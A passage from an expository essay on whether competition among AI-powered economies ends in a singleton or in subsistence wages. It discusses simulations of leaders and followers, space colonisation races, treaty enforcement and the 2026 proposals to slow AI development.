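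American policy partly works against such a plan. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised first pulled away from the others. It says the administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI. But the administration plans to achieve global dominance by exporting technology, which may also help other countries catch up. Forethought's essay suggests that the United States and its allies might instead form a bloc and extend existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in a coup might also be willing to block exports.

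Leaks could become rarer once AI does the research. In a discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that no human would then know the important secrets, and human spies couldn't join a team of AIs. The commenter thought even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The main obstacle is then a coalition that would attack or embargo the leader, and a small nation would be the easiest target.

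A winning bloc might also split. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson thought that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could prevent its regions from breaking away. Continued splitting would leave one very small group in charge, so the risk of splitting could either prevent a singleton or produce a narrow one.

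A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would stay ahead even after others caught up technologically. It is less clear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim more than 60 percent of the solar system, since its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it.

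Davidson also asked whether one company could outgrow the world. It would need most of the world's physical capital as well as the best AI. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories and can double them every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. If doubling takes a year, as he had estimated for the period just after AI can do all work, the company needs almost nine years to overtake everyone else. Competitors would probably have comparable AI long before that, and the government would have time to intervene. Davidson later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, because AI software might improve a great deal before the industrial expansion began.

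### A simulation of leaders and followers

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models several ways that feedback between AI and the economy can widen a lead. Better AI is used more widely, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Copying and the follower's own investment can narrow the lead. In the model, the leader begins with an advantage that lasts between 3 and 24 months.

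Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of two economies, a leader and a follower, with widely varying assumptions. The economies converged in about a fifth of the simulations. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

These fractions are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose. That range made a lead in AI quality increase itself in about five eighths of the runs and fade in the rest. A hundredfold gap appeared in nearly 80 percent of the runs where the lead increased itself and in only about 5 percent of the others, so the first group accounts for 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The simulation can't be used to determine whether a lead would increase itself or fade, which was much of what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

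A follower's ability to respond also depends on whether AI quality reinforces its own lead. Sytsma tested a package of policies that slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, beginning when the leader is five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of cases without this reinforcement, but in only 6 percent of cases with it. The package worked better when it began earlier.

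If the two economies start with equal populations, a hundredfold income gap gives the leader 99 percent of their combined output. Sytsma cautions that this share would not by itself let the leader compel the follower to do anything. The model leaves out alliances, so it can't show whether other countries would unite before the gap grew that large.

### What a singleton would do to wages

If a singleton formed, it could keep human wages high. Suppose an AI worker costs $10 a day to run and does the same work as one person. A levy of $90 a day on each AI worker would allow people to earn up to $100. Under competition, businesses would move to countries without the levy, but a singleton could apply it everywhere. It could also limit the number of AI workers, reserve jobs for humans or hold back automation (as in Korinek and Suh's calculation) without falling behind a rival.

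The definition doesn't require a singleton to do any of this. A singleton that only kept the peace and enforced contracts would still let employers hire the cheapest workers, so wages would fall as they do under competition. A singleton that was also the only employer could pay even less, since workers would have no other offers.

A singleton that cared about people might also let wages fall, because taxing AI workers out of most jobs would waste much of what they could produce. The singleton could instead let AI workers do those jobs and give everyone a share of the output, which would leave people with high incomes and very low wages. The taxes and subsidies Bostrom proposed would protect agents who enjoy life, whether or not anyone paid them to work.

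Under a singleton, humans who own assets would be no more secure than human workers. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that a singleton could redistribute resources however it liked, so only the values it had at its creation would matter. People who bought shares or land beforehand would keep them only if the singleton chose to respect their claims.

Bostrom warned that a bad singleton could be much harder to escape than a bad state. Other countries may overtake a badly run state or invade it. Its people can emigrate, foreign technology and ideas can enter, and reformers can point to more successful neighbours. If a singleton ruled everywhere, none of these remedies would exist. With good enough surveillance and control over people's minds, it might also prevent any revolt from within, so that the oppression never ended. A good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety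 of societies within it.

Readers of Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* (2008) disagreed about whether a singleton was worth the risk. One preferred several contending powers, even if that meant many casualties, arguing that someone would eventually seize control of a singleton and leave little hope of restoring freedom. Yudkowsky answered that power corrupts humans but need not corrupt an AI designed without human weaknesses, though he admitted that building such an AI, and trusting the people who set it up, would not be simple. Another reader favoured a singleton because it could later dissolve itself, whereas nobody could recall a wave of self-copying machines that had already spread into space. However, the singleton would dissolve itself only if whoever controlled it was willing to give up power.

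## Outcomes that are neither a singleton nor subsistence wages

The claim that there are only two outcomes fails if several independent powers can coexist permanently while human wages stay above subsistence. Lasting demand for work that only humans can do would make such a world possible. Income from capital would not, because it can make people rich while leaving their wages low. The other proposed exceptions are a catastrophe, endless upheaval, expansion into space, strong defences and treaties.

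### Catastrophe

*Superintelligence 17* gives the example of an engineered plague that kills all humans. The plague would lead to neither a singleton nor subsistence wages if it also ended the economy. But if the machines survived, AI agents could keep competing, and one of them might still become a singleton.

A smaller disaster would only delay the result. Once machines did most of the work, a plague would no longer raise wages as the Black Death did, so a disaster would have to destroy machines to raise them. If a war destroyed 90 percent of AI hardware and the survivors rebuilt at the recent growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, recovery would take about 18 months. Damage to chip factories and power stations could add years or decades, but wages would fall again afterward.

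A disaster could also help a singleton form. Bostrom noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thought a war fought with weapons of mass destruction might build support for a stronger institution.

The longer competition takes to reach its limit, the more likely it is that a catastrophe happens first. If competing powers run a 0.5 percent risk each year of permanently destroying civilisation, the chance that they destroy it is about 5 percent over ten years, 39 percent over a century and 92 percent over 500 years. Catastrophe is therefore a serious alternative if the limit takes centuries to reach, but much less so if wages collapse within a decade or two.

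### Theft, upheaval and rapid change

Another participant in 2015 suggested that constant stealing could keep the economy from ever stabilizing. But a stolen AI worker does the same job for the thief as it did for its owner, so theft by itself changes neither the number of machines nor the wage. Destroying machines would reduce their number, but while capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, fighters would have to destroy about 78 percent of all machines every year just to keep the total constant.

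Theft could still raise wages by discouraging investment. In Korinek and Suh's model, a machine must earn 14 percent of its price each year to be worth building. If owners had a 20 percent chance of losing the machine to thieves each year, it would have to earn 34 percent. If a $10,000 machine could replace one worker, the wage would then settle at $3,400 a year instead of $1,400. The higher wage is about $65 a week, compared with an extreme poverty line of roughly $26 a week after adjusting for US inflation since 2021.

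Workers would benefit only if the thieves didn't steal their pay. The benefit would also disappear once one power got theft under control within its borders, because investors would build their machines there and sell the machines' work everywhere else.

Assadi argued in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that rapid technological change can also keep a society from reaching a stable state, because the institutions and practices that do best at one stage don't have time to take over before the next. A type with a growth advantage of 5 percentage points takes 92 years to go from 1 percent of the population to half, so it would never get there if a new invention reversed the advantage every 30 years. But a type of AI agent with a 100-point advantage would need less than five years, so inventions would have to come much faster to stop it. If technological progress eventually slows, types with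 a growth advantage will have time to take over.

### Expansion into space

An exponentially growing population eventually outgrows the volume it can reach, because that volume grows only as the cube of time. About 17 million stars lie within 1,000 light years of the Sun. A population that fills one star system needs only 24 doublings to fill them all, since 2^24 is about 16.8 million.

If the population doubles every 25 years, as Malthus supposed, 24 doublings take 600 years. Even a ship at the speed of light would need 1,000 years to reach the farthest of these stars. If the population doubles every five and a half months, as the capacity to run AI agents has recently done, 24 doublings take 11 years, and a ship at the speed of light could reach only about 20 stars in that time.

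Slower growth postpones the problem. After t years of expansion at the speed of light, the reachable volume grows at a yearly rate of

3 / t

This is 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent after 1,000 years. A population with a constant growth rate must eventually grow faster than that. The table gives the time until it fills every star system within reach, assuming that stars are as dense everywhere as they are near the Sun:

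| Population growth | Time until every reachable system is full |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 5.5 months | Outgrows the first system before a ship can reach another star |
| Doubles every 25 years | About 530 years |
| 1 percent a year | About 1,850 years |
| 0.1 percent a year | About 26,500 years |

Real ships would be slower, and stars are sparser above and below the galaxy's disc, so the actual times would be shorter. Expansion into space can keep up with population growth forever only if that growth keeps slowing. A population able to keep slowing its growth could also avoid the Malthusian limit on Earth.

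Even an endless supply of land wouldn't necessarily keep human wages up. Investors would build more machines on it until each machine again earned only its cost, and wages would return to their previous level. Settling space would mainly benefit the owners of the new land and the machines on it.

### What a colonisation race selects for

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to settle the stars. Settlers land in a star system, build up resources and launch ships to other systems. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever reaches one first keeps it. The settlers have different values, and each colony chooses its own strategy. Given enough time, the settlers who advance fastest are the ones occupying the frontier.

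Settlers at the frontier behave as if they were solving this problem:

maximise x / T, subject to R / (C · A) ≥ 1

Here x is the distance a seed travels, and T is the time between the founding of one colony and the next. R is the amount of resources a colony has available for seeds, C is the amount each seed uses, and A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the journey. R / (C · A) is therefore the number of new colonies each colony founds.

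At the frontier, each colony founds exactly one new colony on average. A lineage that averages fewer than one dies out. If a colony expected to found more, say ten, it could launch fewer seeds sooner, and its descendants would pull ahead. So if a colony launches a million seeds, on average all but one are lost. A colony that spent some of its resources on enjoying life would launch later or send fewer seeds, and would fall behind.

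The race would also start too late to prevent crowding at home. In two versions of the model, Hanson found that settlers with these values shouldn't launch seeds until growth where they live has slowed.

Hanson's model allows for large regions behind the frontier that nearly all the settlers have left, with vast resources still unused. A community with no interest in the frontier could live there in comfort, at least until its own population grew to match those resources.

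Hanson's result depends on short hops between stars, which allow selection to act over many generations. *Space races*, a paper on fast settlement of the universe, argues that competition might lead to different strategies if ships travel very long distances and need few generations. Crossing 1,000 light years takes 100 generations in hops of ten light years but only one in a direct flight, so settlers who fly directly would have much less opportunity to lose their original values.

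The result also depends on the lack of property rights. Hanson thought these would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. But the powers could divide up space before anyone leaves. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the settlers' behaviour will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### Futures that almost nobody would choose

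Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture is a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

Three things could prevent such a future, according to Assadi. A world government could ban practices that are harmful but give an advantage. Independent powers could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each power could ignore its competitors. If nothing else would work, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

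P(no world government) · P(no strong coordination) · P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it have failed. With values of 60, 70 and 80 percent, the product is 34 percent. The product falls below 1 percent if all three values are 21 percent. But someone who has already assumed that the world fails to form a government will find it hard to be so confident that it coordinates in some other way.

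An evolutionary future doesn't have to include low wages, and people might choose a future in which machines do all the work. But they could also use each of the three conditions to keep human wages up. A strong defensive advantage is the clearest way to do this without a singleton.

Isolation can protect a weaker group from competition. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers faced no competition from farmers before ships could reach them. Some of their descendants still live in much the same way. Weapons can also protect a weaker power. North Korea has an economy about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and can bombard Seoul with artillery.

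A country that was equally hard to attack could ban AI labour. Its people could then go on working for each other, like the inhabitants of Restrepo's zone without AGI. They would be poor compared with their neighbours but could stay well above subsistence. The country would need enough land, energy and materials of its own, and it would have to keep out AI services as well as armies.

Its defences would also have to last. Distance protected the Andamanese only until navigation improved, and Assadi considers it unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. A civilisation that survived until then would have no outside rivals, but it would still have to control competition among its own members.

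### What a treaty would need

The powers could instead agree to limit the number of AI workers or reserve some jobs for people. Groups have solved similar problems without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots, and each boat moved to the next spot every day. The fishers monitored each other and needed no outside authority. States have also cooperated to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

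It is harder for a government to tell how many copies of an AI agent are running in another country's data centre than for a fisher to see a boat in the wrong spot. Assadi hopes that cryptography could help rivals share only the information they need to reach an agreement. For instance, a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else, might show that a country is under its limit without exposing what its AI workers do.

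Even with good information, rivals may be unable to commit to a settlement. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so they divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 instead of fighting. But the first country is then stronger and can demand more.

One remedy is for each country to pay a deposit that it loses if it is caught cheating. If a country could earn $1 trillion by secretly running extra AI workers, and inspectors had a 50 percent chance of catching it, the deposit would have to exceed $2 trillion. Holding back automation costs more over time, so the temptation to cheat would grow, and the deposit would have to grow with it.

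Rivals might also jointly build machines to enforce the treaty, which Assadi calls treaty bots. Each side would then have to check that the other hadn't tampered with the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard this can be. Contestants wrote software for nuclear inspections that looked legitimate but gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

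Some writers expect AI agents to avoid this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts it, because the code of a large neural network may be no easier for the AI to understand or change than our brains are for us.

Agreement may get easier as the powers grow richer. A power that values every doubling of its wealth equally would gain one doubling by conquering an equal rival, however rich it already is. But the more it owns, the more doublings it would lose in a defeat. Assadi warns that this attitude to wealth is a feature of present human psychology and could change. However, Blume and Easley's work on investors suggests that selection favours the same attitude, so competition might make the surviving powers more willing to compromise.

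A treaty among many powers also has to survive violations. If ten powers each have a 1 percent chance per year of breaking it, and a single violation ends it, the treaty has an even chance of lasting seven years. To make it last much longer, the members need a way to make violators comply again.

### When a treaty becomes a singleton

A treaty that any party can leave without consequences is not a singleton, because a singleton must be able to overrule any of its members. A permanent alliance that can defeat any rebel does count as a singleton.

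Suppose a treaty has inspectors and strong penalties but covers only AI workers, leaving its members their own armies, taxes and borders. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes control over taxation and territory, so read literally it excludes this treaty, although the treaty could keep wages up. Assadi found the border between coordination and world government similarly unclear. It is hard to decide whether the loose confederation of the United States from 1781 to 1789 was one state or many.

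Bostrom also wrote that all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. If that property is enough to make something a singleton, any treaty that permanently protects wages from competition counts as one. He would even count a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same values, so independent powers that all wanted high human wages could form a singleton without a treaty.

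On this broad reading, the claim that only a singleton can stop the competition is nearly true by definition. It means that competition continues unless the competitors coordinate to stop it, which is no reason to think the world needs a central power. The claim is more informative on the literal reading, but a narrow treaty with reliable enforcement could refute it.

Even under the broad reading, outcomes other than these two are possible. A well-defended country could protect its own workers without coordinating with anyone, and customers who insist on human work could keep wages up without intending to.

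### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

AI developers and governments have begun to discuss limiting how quickly AI improves, but not how many copies anyone may run. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. President Trump dismissed the calls and described the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax".

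David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down whenever they like. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel. He also thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. The cartel objection would apply even more directly to a treaty on copying, since limiting the supply of AI workers keeps their price up.

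In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for companies that develop the most capable AI. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the government could block the training or internal use of a dangerous model. After building a much more capable model, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

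A law requiring a 90-day wait for each new generation of AI would slow AI development but not stop it. If each generation takes six months to build with help from the previous one, the wait would increase this to nine months, so eight generations would take six years instead of four. People would have two more years to prepare for competition from AI workers.

Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he doesn't want to give up the benefits. He wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. The two countries have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

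Some critics want stricter limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of the plan but worried that a determined company could get around the audits and risk reports. He also wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties joined. The answer matters because a treaty could remove the fear of falling behind a rival but wouldn't persuade someone who opposes a pause because of AI's benefits.

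The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November, is international but has no means of enforcement. In the text published by Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to develop common methods for evaluating AI and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to maintain ways to shut down their models, but they support independent evaluation only "where appropriate".

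Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. Stanciuc listed six signatory countries, while the Dutch government's list has nine, including Japan and the United Kingdom.

The United States, China, Google and Meta haven't signed the declaration. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective it can be without the two countries that lead in AI. A treaty limiting copying would have a worse problem with the same members, because anyone outside it could build as many AI workers as they liked and sell their services to everyone else. But the arrangements for testing models and reporting incidents could give governments some of the inspection experience such a treaty would require.

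### Whether the limit matters more than the path

If most of these outcomes only delay the limit case, their importance depends on how much a delay matters. One participant in 2015 was mainly interested in how soon wages would fall, while another thought the limit case was certainly more important than the timeline.

The second view is strong because the final state could last so long. Assadi pointed out that even a million years of world government would be a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can still support life. If that time is about a billion years, a million years is 0.1 percent of it, and a century-long transition is a ten-millionth. Someone who cares equally about people whenever they live would then care mostly about what comes after the transition.

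People today have much more influence over the next century than over the distant future. Improving one century for certain is worth as much as a one-in-ten-million chance of improving a billion years by the same amount per year. Assadi admitted that if competition shapes history more than choice does, efforts to prevent an evolutionary future may achieve little. A catastrophe could also prevent competition from reaching its long-run outcome.

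The disagreement is partly about two different limits. Filling all the available space, or replacing every less competitive way of life, could take centuries or much longer. Wages could fall to the running cost of a machine within years or decades of AI learning to do every job, because that requires only enough copies of the AI. Barnett's estimate of a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years is about the earlier limit. Many people alive today would experience it, so it matters even to people who don't care about the distant future.

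The path can also determine the outcome. Assadi argued that advanced AI systems could preserve a society's values indefinitely, because they don't age, can store information without errors, and could be reset if their goals drift. Rules adopted during the transition might therefore last far longer than any past constitution. The powers are most likely to agree on such rules while they are still roughly equal, because a power that expects to outgrow the others has little reason to sign.
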